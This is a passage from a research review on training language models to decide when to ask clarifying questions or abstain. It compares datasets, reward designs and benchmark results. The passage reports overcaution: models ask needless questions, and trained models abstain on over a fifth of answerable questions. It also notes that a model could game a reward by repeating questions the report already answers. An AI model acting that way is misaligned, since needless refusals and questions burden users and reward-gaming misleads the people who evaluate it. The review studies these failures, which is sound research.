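| Preference training, adjusted for length | 85.7% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 91.4% | 97.2% | 100% |

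After imitation or plain preference training, the model asked equally often when an argument was missing, but imitation nearly halved its correct tool calls. The researchers suggest that imitation showed the model questions and tool calls without teaching it when to use each. The benchmark result doesn't distinguish unneeded questions from badly formed calls, so the model trained by imitation may have made mistakes other than asking unneeded questions.

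The last training row corrects for a side effect of pairing. When an argument is missing, the preferred dialogue is always longer than the rejected one (4.1 turns on average, against 2.8) because it includes the extra questions and answers. The preference loss sums a score over turns, so the longer dialogue got an advantage from its length alone, and the model learned less from the comparison. Jung and colleagues divided the scores by a term that depends on the number of turns and subtracted a fixed margin. With the margin in place, adding the length correction raised the rate of needed questions from 77.8% to 91.7%. All of these figures come from a single run, and the percentages are consistent with a test of only 36 requests with a missing argument, in which case the improvement is five requests. The collapse in tool calls is too large for the single run and small test to matter.

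In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) train a model to abstain using a loss that contrasts versions of the same question. They gave each of 2,400 questions four versions with different evidence: unrelated, partial, just sufficient, and sufficient with extra material. The model should abstain on the first two and answer on the last two. Like an irrelevant deletion, the extra material changes the input but not the correct action.

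Besides the usual loss for each version, Evidence Sufficiency Boundary Training adds a penalty unless the model clearly prefers abstaining on the partial version and answering on the just-sufficient one. The researchers compared it with two other ways of training the same 3B model on the same questions. One gives the model a special rejection token, and the other teaches it to declare whether it is sure.

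| Training method | Abstained, evidence insufficient | Answered, evidence just sufficient | Answer stable after extra material | Switched at the right version | Unneeded abstention on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary training | 93.4% | 83.3% | 71.9% | 80.7% | 23.4% |
| Rejection token | 92.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% | 23.6% |
| Sure or unsure | 90.4% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.2% | 24.7% |
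| Sufficient versions only | 0% | 100% | 65.8% | 0% | 0% |

Boundary training was best at locating the switch from abstaining to answering, but it beat the rejection token by only 2.6 points, with one run of each. The rejection token had the larger selectivity gap, the difference in abstention rates between insufficient and just-sufficient evidence. If failures to answer count as abstaining, that gap is about 86 points for the rejection token and 77 for boundary training. Extra material also disrupted the model more often after boundary training.

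Both methods abstained needlessly on more than a fifth of ordinary answerable questions, so having four versions of every question did not prevent overcaution. The comparison can't show whether pairing helped, because every method that learned to abstain had the same matched versions.

### Separating pairing from the share

Strict pairing fixes the share of underspecified tasks at 50%. Jung and colleagues' dataset has 7,833 comparisons for complete requests and 7,832 for requests with a missing argument, plus 1,129 where no tool fits. Sato and colleagues have 4,800 sufficient and 4,800 insufficient versions. Zhang, Peng and colleagues varied the share in their faithfulness sweep but scored models on pairs. An even mix is a poor choice if most real requests are complete. In the earlier worked example, a model trained at 50% and used where only 10% of requests were underspecified had a higher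 total penalty than one that never asked.

A developer can keep the pairs and still choose the share of incomplete tasks by weighting the two versions differently. For a share of π, the incomplete version gets a weight of π / (1 − π) relative to its complete twin, which is 1/3 for a share of 25% and 1/9 for a share of 10%. Adding a third version with an irrelevant deletion makes two complete tasks for each incomplete one, which lowers the unweighted share to 33%. The weight for the incomplete version then becomes 2π / (1 − π), which is 2/9 for a share of 10% and 2 for a share of 50%.

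Sampling has the same effect. From 1,000 pairs, a developer can use all 1,000 complete versions and 111 of the incomplete ones, so that about 10% of the tasks are incomplete. Most complete tasks then lack a twin, but if the 111 are chosen at random, topics and styles remain about equally common in both groups, and the model still can't use them as shortcuts. A selection that favours some tasks would create shortcuts again. For example, if the developer keeps only incomplete versions that a model already handles well, difficulty becomes a cue.

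In reinforcement learning, sampling is the natural choice. GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, so it never compares replies to the complete version of a booking with replies to the incomplete one. Pairing therefore helps only by balancing the cues across the whole set, and drawing the two versions at different rates preserves that balance.

Losses that compare the two versions of a request directly need more than reweighted examples. Sato and colleagues' penalty requires the same margin on both sides of the boundary, so it still pulls towards an even split unless the developer also changes the margins. In preference training like that of Jung and colleagues, each comparison belongs to one version of a request, so weighting the comparisons is enough.

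Pairing also reduces the variety of tasks. A budget of 10,000 examples covers 10,000 different tasks without pairing, 5,000 with pairs and about 3,300 with three versions of each. A model that already separates complete from incomplete requests well may gain more from new kinds of task than from seeing the same ones again. None of these studies measures that trade-off, which would require training on paired and unpaired versions of the same material at a fixed share and size. The control in the optics experiment comes closest, but it compares extra tasks of the old kind with tasks that include an irrelevant cut.

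## What does withholding more or less information teach?

"Book a table for four at Luca's this Friday at 7:30 pm" has counted as a complete request so far, but it doesn't specify whether the diners want to sit inside or outside. Nearly every request leaves out some detail. Whether the assistant should ask depends on how likely it is to guess the missing detail correctly and how bad a wrong guess would be. Completeness is therefore a matter of degree, and a training set can include requests that are missing more or less information.

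Suppose the user wants to sit outside, and the fullest version of the request includes that preference. The table below removes one detail at a time. The penalty for a question is 0.1, as in the earlier booking example, and a booking at the wrong time loses the full value of 1. The other numbers are invented. Let g be the chance of a correct guess and L the loss from a wrong one.

| Missing from the request | g | L | Cost of guessing silently | Cost of guessing and saying so | Cheapest move |
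|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | n/a | n/a | 0 | n/a | Book |
| "pm" (Luca's rarely serves breakfast) | 99% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Book |
| "outside" | 60% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Book inside and say so |
| "at 7:30 pm" | 25% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.22 | Ask |

The cost of a silent guess is (1 − g) × L. If the assistant states its assumption, the user can correct it:

cost of a stated guess = n + (1 − g) × [r × f + (1 − r) × L]

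Here n is the penalty for making the user read the note (0.01), r is the chance that the user notices a wrong assumption (80%) and f is the penalty for making the user fix it (0.1). Because the user may correct a wrong guess, the stated guess is the best move when "outside" is missing. If Luca's doesn't allow changes, r is effectively zero, the penalty for the stated guess is 0.13, and the assistant should ask.

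How much information is withheld thus determines how much harm guessing is likely to do, which is one of the two factors that set the threshold for asking. If a developer removes "pm" from a task and marks a question as the right reply, the model learns to ask about things it could have worked out.

### Stating an assumption instead of asking

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives similar guidance. According to the version that *SpecEval* (2025) used to test models, trivial questions "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". The rules also warn that a wrong assumption can lead to actions that are hard to reverse, such as a payment.

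Benchmarks disagree about whether stating an assumption counts as success. *ClarEval* treats a coding agent that writes "I will assume the data is sorted" as having invented a constraint to avoid clarifying. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives credit for asking rather than guessing or offering several options, but its test questions all lack crucial information, which puts them in the last row of the table. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, puts stated assumptions in their own category, between asking and showing no sign of noticing the missing information. *AgentHabit* (2026) also separates flagged assumptions from unflagged ones, and has a category for agents that proceed and ask at the same time. An assistant could do this by holding a restaurant table for 7:30 and asking whether the time suits.

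These choices matter if developers use the same scoring for training. ClarEval's rule would give a model no incentive to learn what the third row of the booking table shows.

Stating assumptions helps only if users can tell which ones to check. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), language agents turned engineering briefs into specifications for design software. In one setting, the agents' notes mentioned an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications and 19 of the 41 right ones, so an engineer who followed up on every such note would have checked 24 specifications to catch five errors. The agents also asked 45 questions about fully stated briefs. Limiting questions to items the agent had tagged as assumed removed those questions but lost three correct results.

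Asking can do harm when the agent could have found the answer itself. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The run with the original request passed without the agent asking a question.

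### Grading by how much is missing

The simplest way to vary how underspecified the training requests are is to remove different numbers of details. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) did this for image generation, using very detailed descriptions of photographs as the complete requests. A language model split each description into separate details and gave each one an importance weight between 0 and 1. The researchers then removed between 1 and 15 details, with every number equally likely and the more important details more likely to be removed. Another model rewrote what was left as a natural request.

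The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user and then wrote its own full description. Its reward was the share of the missing value it recovered:

recovered share = (total weight of the hidden details it recovered) ÷ (total weight of all hidden details)

If the hidden details are a time with a weight of 1 and "outside" with a weight of 0.3, a model that recovers only the time scores 77%. In training, M R and colleagues weighted every detail equally, so the same result would score 50%. They found that the two scores correlate at 0.985 or above, probably because the removal step already favours important details. Importance therefore affected what the model had to ask about, but not the reward for each answer.

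During training, the assistant had to ask exactly one question per hidden detail, so it could learn what to ask but not how many questions to ask. With a simulated user who answered everything, training raised the share of recovered details from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the assistant couldn't ask, training made no significant difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the gain came from better questions.

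The researchers then let the trained models decide when to stop asking questions, up to a limit of two per hidden detail. They had trained one copy with a patient user, who answers every question, and another with an impatient user, who may stop at any point.

| Trained with | Tested with | Answered questions, compared with one per hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Patient user | Patient user | 1.86 fewer |
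| Patient user | Impatient user | 0.45 fewer (not significant) |
| Impatient user | Patient user | 4.78 fewer |
| Impatient user | Impatient user | 2.27 fewer |

For the impatient user, the baseline is the number of questions that user answers when the model asks one per hidden detail. The share of details recovered fell by 7.2 to 13.3 points when the models chose how many questions to ask, which M R and colleagues describe as asking too little. But asking less may be reasonable. The number of hidden details is drawn from 1 to 15 and averages eight, so 13.3 points is about one detail. The model that skipped nearly five questions therefore lost roughly one detail. Whether those questions were worth asking depends on how much they burden the user, which the reward did not account for.

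Because the draw never includes zero, every training request has something missing, so the model never sees one that needs no questions. For the same reason, the test can't measure how often the model asks unneeded questions. Extending the draw to zero would make one request in 16 complete, but the reward would need a new definition, because it divides zero by zero when nothing is hidden. The study with 76 human participants has the same problem, since the assistant asked a question every turn until the participant stopped. The trained assistant produced closer matches to the target images with fewer answers per round (2.81 against 4.90), which is evidence that it asks better questions but doesn't show that it knows when to ask.

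Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, do include complete requests. Their benchmark, VagueBench, starts with 4,930 real queries to a commercial assistant. Each contains on average 1.36 goals, such as summarizing, and 4.63 details, such as a format or a budget. The researchers made two degraded versions of each query:

- The intent-vague version blurs the goal but keeps the details. A request to summarize an article in five bullet points becomes a request to "work on" it in five bullet points. On average, 77.0% of the goals and details remain.
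- The fully vague version also removes most of the details, leaving something like "Help me work on this article". On average, 18.7% remain.

The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked at each level. The last two rows show models trained on conversations built from the training queries, in which a stronger model proposed questions and a simulated user answered them. The supervised model imitated the best conversations, while DialogGRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compared alternative questions at each point in a conversation.

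| Qwen3.5-27B | Asked, complete | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Prompt that encourages questions | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
| Uncertainty-based planning, no training | 56.4% | 58.8% | 62.4% |
| Supervised training | 6.4% | 82.0% | 85.6% |
| DialogGRPO | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more often but not more selectively, and the model asked slightly more about complete queries than about intent-vague ones. Training produced a large gap in how often the model asked between complete and vague queries. It produced almost no gap between the two vague levels, although intent-vague queries lack about a quarter of the information and fully vague ones about four fifths. Two annotators, who could see the complete query next to the vague one, likewise judged that a question was warranted for at least 96% of the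 intent-vague queries and all of the fully vague ones. A missing goal is usually enough to justify a question even when nothing else is missing, so both levels belong at the end of the scale where the model should ask.

The benefit of asking did differ between levels. Zhang, Bao and colleagues scored how well the final answer covered the goals and details in the full query, on a scale from 0 to 1. After DialogGRPO, this score rose by 0.29 on fully vague queries, by 0.15 on intent-vague ones and by 0.16 on complete ones. The model hardly ever asked questions about complete queries, so the training evidently improved the answers themselves, and the questions may have added little on intent-vague queries.

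The trained model was also much less likely to ask about subtle gaps than about large ones. It asked for clarification on 16.3% of AmbigQA's ambiguous trivia questions, up from 1.1% before training. A Gemma model with the same training asked on 34.4%. Training on large gaps may have taught the models to ask only about large gaps, but trivia questions also differ from requests to an assistant in other ways.

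### Grading by what goes wrong

Counting missing details doesn't show whether they matter. *LHAW*, the benchmark of long tasks mentioned earlier, takes both a prediction and a test of importance. A language model first splits a task into segments and scores each at 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and for guessability. It then ranks the segments:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

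This is the cost of a silent guess from the booking table in coarser units. The benchmark's creators, at Scale AI, removed one or two segments per task, and the segments could specify the goal, a constraint, an input or background knowledge. They then ran agents several times on each shortened task, without questions, and sorted the tasks by what happened:

- Outcome-critical: every run failed.
- Divergent: some runs succeeded, and the results varied.
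- Benign: every run succeeded, so the agents could infer what was missing.
- New task: every run reached the same result, which wasn't the original one but did satisfy the shortened request.

Some deletions create a new task that is still complete, such as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. Of 233 shortened office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks, so more than a third of the deletions did not make the agents fail in the intended way.

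How a developer removes a segment also matters. When the researchers replaced segments with vague phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash completed 19.2% of the tasks, compared with 29.6% when they deleted the segments. They suggest that a vague phrase invites a confident guess, while a deletion may leave a visible gap. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that an ambiguous request shows its competing readings while missing information leaves no trace. The LHAW comparison measured task success, not whether the agent noticed the gap, so it doesn't settle which kind is easier to notice.

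The next table shows success on 100 shortened tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, with and without a tool for asking the user. A task counts as a success if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Model | Outcome-critical, without → with questions | Divergent, without → with | Benign, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 70% | 73% → 77% | 90% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 64% | 57% → 70% | 90% → 90% |
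| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% → 52% | 77% → 87% | 95% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% → 52% | 67% → 67% | 100% → 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 76% | 53% → 63% | 95% → 85% |

Being able to ask added 44 to 62 points on outcome-critical tasks, 0 to 13 on divergent ones, and on average nothing on benign ones. GPT-5.2 did worse on the benign tasks, but only by two tasks out of 20. These differences are the clearest evidence that the value of a question depends on the task's level, and they support the booking table's advice to proceed when a detail is easy to infer.

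A judge model also read the runs in which agents asked something and flagged those with too many questions or too few.

| Model | Runs with a question, MCP-Atlas | Flagged for over-clarifying | Flagged for under-clarifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 8% | 31% |

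Models that ask more often have more runs with too many questions and generally fewer with too few, which suggests that much of the difference between them is in their threshold for asking. However, every task in the benchmark has something removed, so the over-clarifying rate does not measure how often models ask when no question is needed. The under-clarifying rate also leaves out runs in which the agent asked nothing.

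### Grading by how many answers fit

*AQUA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) grades questions about photographs by how many objects they could refer to. It scores each object's prominence, mainly by size and partly by position. A vague question is easy to resolve when one object is prominent, while two or three prominent objects call for a list of answers and five or more call for a clarifying question. Listing answers works much like stating an assumption, since the user gets something useful at once and can pick the part that applies.

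Their training set has 900 questions at each of four levels, so asking is the right response a quarter of the time. They trained two small models by imitation and then with a short stage of reinforcement learning that used 15 questions per level. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the response intended for the level. For the last column, three people per question chose between answering, listing and asking, on 50 questions per level.

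| Level | Right response | Untrained | Imitation | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: the question names a clear object | Answer | 97.1% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 50 of 50 |
| 1: "this" has one obvious meaning | Infer and answer | 0.1% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 48 of 50 |
| 2: two or three meanings | List the answers | 33.3% | 61.3% | 82.2% | 32 of 50 |
| 3: many meanings | Ask | 0.8% | 82.1% | 86.3% | 32 of 50 |

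The 0.1% score at level 1 makes the untrained model look worse than it was. The model should answer at both levels 0 and 1, and the human raters had a single option for both, but the scoring requires a level-1 reply to be recognizably different from a level-0 reply. Even GPT-5 scored only 0.7% at level 1 without special instructions.

Training taught the model to use all four responses. The reinforcement learning stage then raised level 2 by 21 points and lowered level 1 by 15. Jang and Kim call the loss at level 1 slight, which is fair for their other model (82.7% to 80.0%) but not for this one. The boundary between inferring one meaning and listing several probably moved, so the model now lists answers for some questions with one obvious meaning. Moving any of the boundaries between the four levels helps the level on one side and hurts the level on the other.

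People disagreed on more than a third of the questions at levels 2 and 3, often because three or four objects could fit, so the boundaries are partly a matter of taste. A model that matches the intended response 82% or 86% of the time at those levels has probably learned the dataset's rule for counting objects, which isn't the same as learning what users prefer.

### What the scales measure

The four scales can't be read against each other, because each puts something different on its axis.

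| Work | What sets the level | How the researchers measured it | Fully specified requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M R and colleagues | Number of details removed | A random draw from 1 to 15 | None |
| Zhang, Bao and colleagues | Kind of information removed | Share of goals and details left (100%, 77% or 19%) | Yes |
| *LHAW* | Effect on the task | Repeated runs by agents | None; benign tasks are closest |
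| Jang and Kim | Number of possible meanings | Count of prominent objects in the photo | Yes |

Withholding more details can make a task harder. On MCP-Atlas, the five models in LHAW averaged 50.5% success with one segment missing and 39.3% with two when they could not ask questions. When they could ask, the averages were 70.5% and 72.9%, so a second missing segment did no further harm when a user could supply it. However, VagueBench shows that a single missing goal can matter as much as losing nearly everything.

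LHAW's measure comes closest to the expected loss from guessing, which is what a developer needs, but it depends on the agent. On outcome-critical software tasks, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45%. One model may be able to guess a detail that another cannot, so a developer who grades tasks this way should run the trials with the model they intend to train and repeat them as it improves.

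### Graded training against a two-way split

None of these experiments shows that training on several levels gives a smoother threshold than training on complete and incomplete tasks alone. LHAW involved no training, M R and colleagues left out complete requests, and Zhang, Bao and colleagues did not compare their mix with one that had a single vague level. Jang and Kim mainly compared their model with untrained and prompted models, not with one trained on a two-way version of their data.

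In theory, withholding different amounts of information should help a model learn when to ask. Suppose the assistant can only guess or ask, and it trains on complete booking requests and requests without a time. Guessing loses no reward on the complete requests and 0.75 on the others. A model that asks whenever a guess would lose more than 0.01 earns the same reward as one that asks only above 0.7, so this training doesn't determine what either will do when "outside" is missing. Adding requests without "pm" and requests without "outside" forces the threshold to fall between 0.01 and 0.12, a range that includes the correct value of 0.1. The best policy switches abruptly from guessing to asking at the threshold, so a gradual change isn't really the goal and mostly reflects uncertainty about how much reward a guess would lose.

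The only gradual change in these results came from a model without any clarification training. LHAW tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two prompts, one describing a user waiting to answer questions and the other a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The model's questions fell from 0.99 per run on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user to 0.22 on benign tasks with the executive, with the other combinations in between. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124, and asking improved its partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive.

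Training on only vague and precise tasks may be enough to teach a model to tell the two extremes apart. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on 12 vague copies and one precise copy of each task (92% underspecified), and report that it asks only when necessary. To find out what the intermediate levels add, researchers would have to train two copies of a model with the same share of tasks that call for a question. One copy's tasks would be missing only decisive details, while the other's would be missing details of every level of importance. The researchers would then compare how often each copy asks as the consequences of a wrong guess become more serious.

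## How do rewards change what a given mix teaches?

A training set in which 92% of the tasks are underspecified, like the one Sun and colleagues used, can still teach a model not to ask unneeded questions, as long as each one loses enough reward. The threshold formula multiplies this share by the penalties, so a developer can move the asking threshold by changing either. In real training, though, the two changes can have quite different effects, and some rewards create bad habits that no mix would correct.

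### Doubling the penalty or doubling the number

Suppose a training set has 250 booking requests without a time and 750 with one. An unneeded question has a penalty of 1 and a missed gap has a penalty of 3, as in the earlier worked example. The total penalty over the set is

250 × 3 × (1 − hit rate) + 750 × 1 × unneeded-question rate

Doubling either the penalty for a missed gap or the number of requests without a time doubles the first term. The table gives the totals for three assistants.

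| Training set | Time missing | Time given | Penalty for a missed gap | Always asks | Never asks | Asks on 80% and 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 | 750 | 3 | 750 | 750 | 262.5 |
| Penalty doubled | 250 | 750 | 6 | 750 | 1,500 | 412.5 |
| Number doubled | 500 | 750 | 3 | 750 | 1,500 | 412.5 |

Any other assistant would also get the same total under either change, so both favour the same policy. Each change halves the likelihood ratio at which the model should ask, from 1 to 0.5. Doubling the number of underspecified tasks raises their share from 25% to 40%, because it doubles their odds (from 1:3 to 2:3), not their share.

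This works only if the penalty applies to one kind of episode, because a flat penalty on every question also makes needed questions less attractive. With the booking rewards (1 for a correct booking, one guess in four correct), raising the flat penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the loss from an unneeded question and cuts the gain from a needed one from 0.65 to 0.55. The odds that a question is needed must therefore be 2.4 times as high for asking to have the higher expected reward. The advantage of a flat penalty is that nobody has to label which requests are complete.

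### Why the two differ during training

A model learns from batches of sampled episodes, and a rare kind of episode is missing from most batches. If each batch has 32 requests, a developer can make 10% of them incomplete, or make 1% incomplete and multiply the reward on those by ten. The total weight of the incomplete requests in a batch averages 3.2 either way, but its standard deviation is 1.7 with the 10% share and 5.6 with the 1% share. With the 1% share, 72% of batches contain no incomplete request, compared with 3% with the 10% share. The model also sees a tenth as many different missing details with the 1% share.

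GRPO adds a bigger complication, because it rescales the rewards within each group of replies:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight replies to a complete request contain a needless question. With a penalty of 1, the group average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two replies with questions get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. With a penalty of 2, the average and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. Doubling the number of complete requests instead gives the model twice as many groups that discourage needless questions.

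In the extreme case, this removes the penalties from the threshold formula. If the reward depends only on whether the reply asked and whether a detail was missing, every group with both kinds of reply pushes the model equally hard, whatever the penalties. For requests that look alike to it, the model then learns to ask only if more than half are incomplete. With penalties of 1 and 3, it should start asking when 25% are incomplete, but GRPO would teach it to start at 50%. The developer would need three times as many incomplete tasks to correct this.

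Most rewards also depend on other things, such as whether the final answer was right, and this restores part of the effect of the reward's size. If the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 and half the replies ask, a difference of 0.3 between asking and not asking becomes 0.70 after normalisation. A difference of 0.6 becomes 1.20, and one of 1.2 becomes 1.66. The normalised difference cannot exceed 2, and each doubling of the original difference adds less than the last.

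### CIGAsk and the bonus for asking at the right time

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify*, kept the mix fixed and changed the reward. Their method, CIGAsk, uses GRPO to train a model to either answer a question or ask for clarification first. The main dataset is PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. In one example, someone asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" when the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019.

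The reward has three parts. The model earns up to 1 for the overlap between its final answer and the correct one. It also earns credit for each useful question, which a frozen copy of the model measures by estimating how much more probable the user's reply makes the correct answer. The last part is a bonus that depends on whether the request was ambiguous and whether the model asked anything:

| Request | Asked at least once | Never asked |
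|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues wanted to reserve positive bonuses for clarifying ambiguous requests, so a model that stays silent on a clear request gets 0 instead of +0.3. Under GRPO, the difference between the rewards for asking and staying silent on the same type of request matters. That difference is 0.6 for an ambiguous request and 0.3 for a clear one. If silence on a clear request earned +0.3, both differences would be 0.6, and asking would have the higher expected reward only when a request was more than 50% likely to be ambiguous. With a reward of 0, that threshold falls to 33%. In expectation, this is the same as doubling the number of ambiguous requests, which would raise PACIFIC's ambiguous share from 16% to 28%.

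The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC. All of the reinforcement-learning runs used the same 16% mix.

| Method | Hit rate | Unneeded-question rate | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Prompt to ask first, then answer | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Prompt that leaves the choice to the model | 32.9% | 41.0% | −8.1 points |
| Supervised training only | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
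| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 points |
| Without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 points |
| Without the credit for useful questions | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 points |
| Full CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 points |

Adding the bonus raised the hit rate from 17.1% to 87.3%, a larger change than most of the abstention experiments got by varying the mix. The model became much more willing to ask, and its sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.85 to 1.78. The credit for useful questions raised the hit rate and the unneeded-question rate by about 10 points each, so it mostly lowered the model's threshold for asking. It also made the answers after a question more accurate.

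The supervised model never asked a clarifying question in the test, although its training set consisted of about 1,300 clarification dialogues. Reinforcement learning could still teach it to ask, probably because the model samples its replies at random during training but always gives its most probable reply in the test. It can therefore occasionally ask questions in training that it would never ask in the test.

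The hit rate rose and then fell as the bonus grew, from 68.1% at a bonus of 0.1 to 87.3% at 0.3 and 78.9% at 0.5. Normalisation would explain why most of the gain came from the first 0.1, but not why the hit rate fell at 0.5. All of the paper's results come from a single random seed, so the fall may be due to chance.

Li and colleagues repeated the training on two other starting models with the same mix and bonus. The threshold formula predicts each model's rates from its d′ and the 16% share. The table shows these predictions for two cases, one where normalisation cancels the 2-to-1 difference between the rows of the bonus table and one where the difference counts in full. Each cell gives the hit rate, then the unneeded-question rate.

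| Starting model | d′ | Predicted, difference cancelled | Predicted, difference counted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8 | 78%, 2% | 85%, 4% | 81.3%, 3.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 2.3 | 66%, 3% | 76%, 6% | 71.2%, 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8 | 49%, 3% | 64%, 8% | 87.3%, 26.0% |

Gemma and Zephyr fall between the two predictions, as expected if normalisation cancels part of the difference. Qwen asks far more than either prediction implies. The rewards for correct answers and useful questions also favour asking about ambiguous requests, but this is true for all three models, so it doesn't explain why Qwen is different.

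Li and colleagues also trained separate models on Abg-CoQA, where 22% of the examples are ambiguous, and AmbigNQ, where 79% are, without tuning the bonus for either. By the formula, a model trained with the same bonus should need evidence only about one-twentieth as strong to ask a question on AmbigNQ as on PACIFIC. The paper reports answer accuracy on Abg-CoQA and AmbigNQ but hit and unneeded-question rates only for PACIFIC, so this prediction is untested.

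To check for excessive asking, Li and colleagues gave the model 500 questions from each of two trivia sets that it hadn't trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions. They take this as a sign of restraint, which seems right for TriviaQA. The NQ Open result is harder to interpret because its questions come from the same collection of search queries as AmbigNQ, whose annotators found most questions ambiguous. The model could therefore have missed many ambiguous questions.

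### Rewards that never apply to complete requests

Penalizing useless questions doesn't make up for a lack of fully specified tasks. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) built AskBench, a benchmark of medical, mathematical and reasoning questions with details removed, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on similar questions. Each question comes with a list of the missing details, and a judge model checks which ones the trained model asks about.

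| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Gives an answer | −2.0 |
| Before the last | Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about some of them | +0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Last | Gives the correct answer | +1.0 |
| Last | Gives a wrong answer | −1.0 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues drew their reinforcement-learning batches from the questions with details removed, and they don't describe including any complete questions. Their reward formula wouldn't suit complete questions, because answering correctly on the first of three turns would earn −2, while asking two pointless questions before answering correctly would earn −0.6.

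Training raised accuracy on AskBench's incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. Zhao and colleagues then tested the model on IN3, a set of vague and clear instructions. After training, it asked about 94.1% of the vague instructions, up from 64.7%, but also about 37.5% of the clear ones, up from 0%, so the selectivity gap between the two rates shrank from 64.7 to 56.6 points. A second model, trained to correct false claims in a request, asked about every vague instruction and half of the clear ones. These percentages would fit a test set of only 17 vague and 8 clear instructions, in which case 37.5% would be three unneeded questions. They describe the change as a conservative bias that developers can tune to their interaction budget, but developers using this reward would first need to add complete tasks and a rule for scoring them.

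Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, made the reward for asking conditional on the final answer. A correct answer earns a base score, and a model that asked something on the way can earn up to the same amount again:

extra reward = base score × efficiency × helpfulness

Efficiency is 1 when the model asks one question and falls to 0 at five, and a judge model rates helpfulness from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets no reward, even if the model asked good questions.

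The formula does not penalize asking about a complete request. A correct answer after one question with a helpfulness of 0.4 earns 1.4 times the base score, while a correct answer without a question earns the base score. Chen and colleagues argue that the design rewards direct answers to clear queries, but a correct direct answer can at best tie with a correct answer after one question, and only if the judge gives the needless question a score of 0.

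On Abg-CoQA, their model asked for clarification on 49.5% of ambiguous questions and 29.5% of clear ones, compared with 15.4% and 4.4% for GPT-4o. The trained model had a larger selectivity gap (20 points to 11) but a lower d′ (0.53 to 0.69), so its larger gap came from asking more often overall. The researchers also trained the model with each half of the extra reward alone. With only the helpfulness half, it took 2.63 turns per mathematics problem, compared with 1.80 for the full reward. With only the efficiency half, accuracy fell from 32.7% to 25.1% because the model stopped asking too soon.

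### Penalties for questions the request already answers

Another option is to score the individual question instead of the decision to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this in *Asking What Matters*, for the 8B model that questions users about software tasks. After supervised training, the model often asked about details that the bug report already contained, such as which exit code a build returned when the report said it was 1. The researchers therefore built a reward with four scores, each a fraction between 0 and 1:

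- Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer.
- Diversity is the share of questions that don't resemble the model's other questions.
- Answerability is the share of questions that the complete report answers.
- Relevance weights each question by how strongly that kind of information predicts success, with error messages at the top.

The reward is the average of four scores, and the judge checks non-redundancy first. If fewer than half of the questions are new, the model gets zero for everything and the judge doesn't check the other scores. For example, if the model asks four questions and the report already answers two, the model scores 0.5 for non-redundancy and can still earn the other scores. If the report already answers three, the model earns nothing. Without this check, a model could raise its answerability score by repeating questions from the report,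 since those are always answerable.

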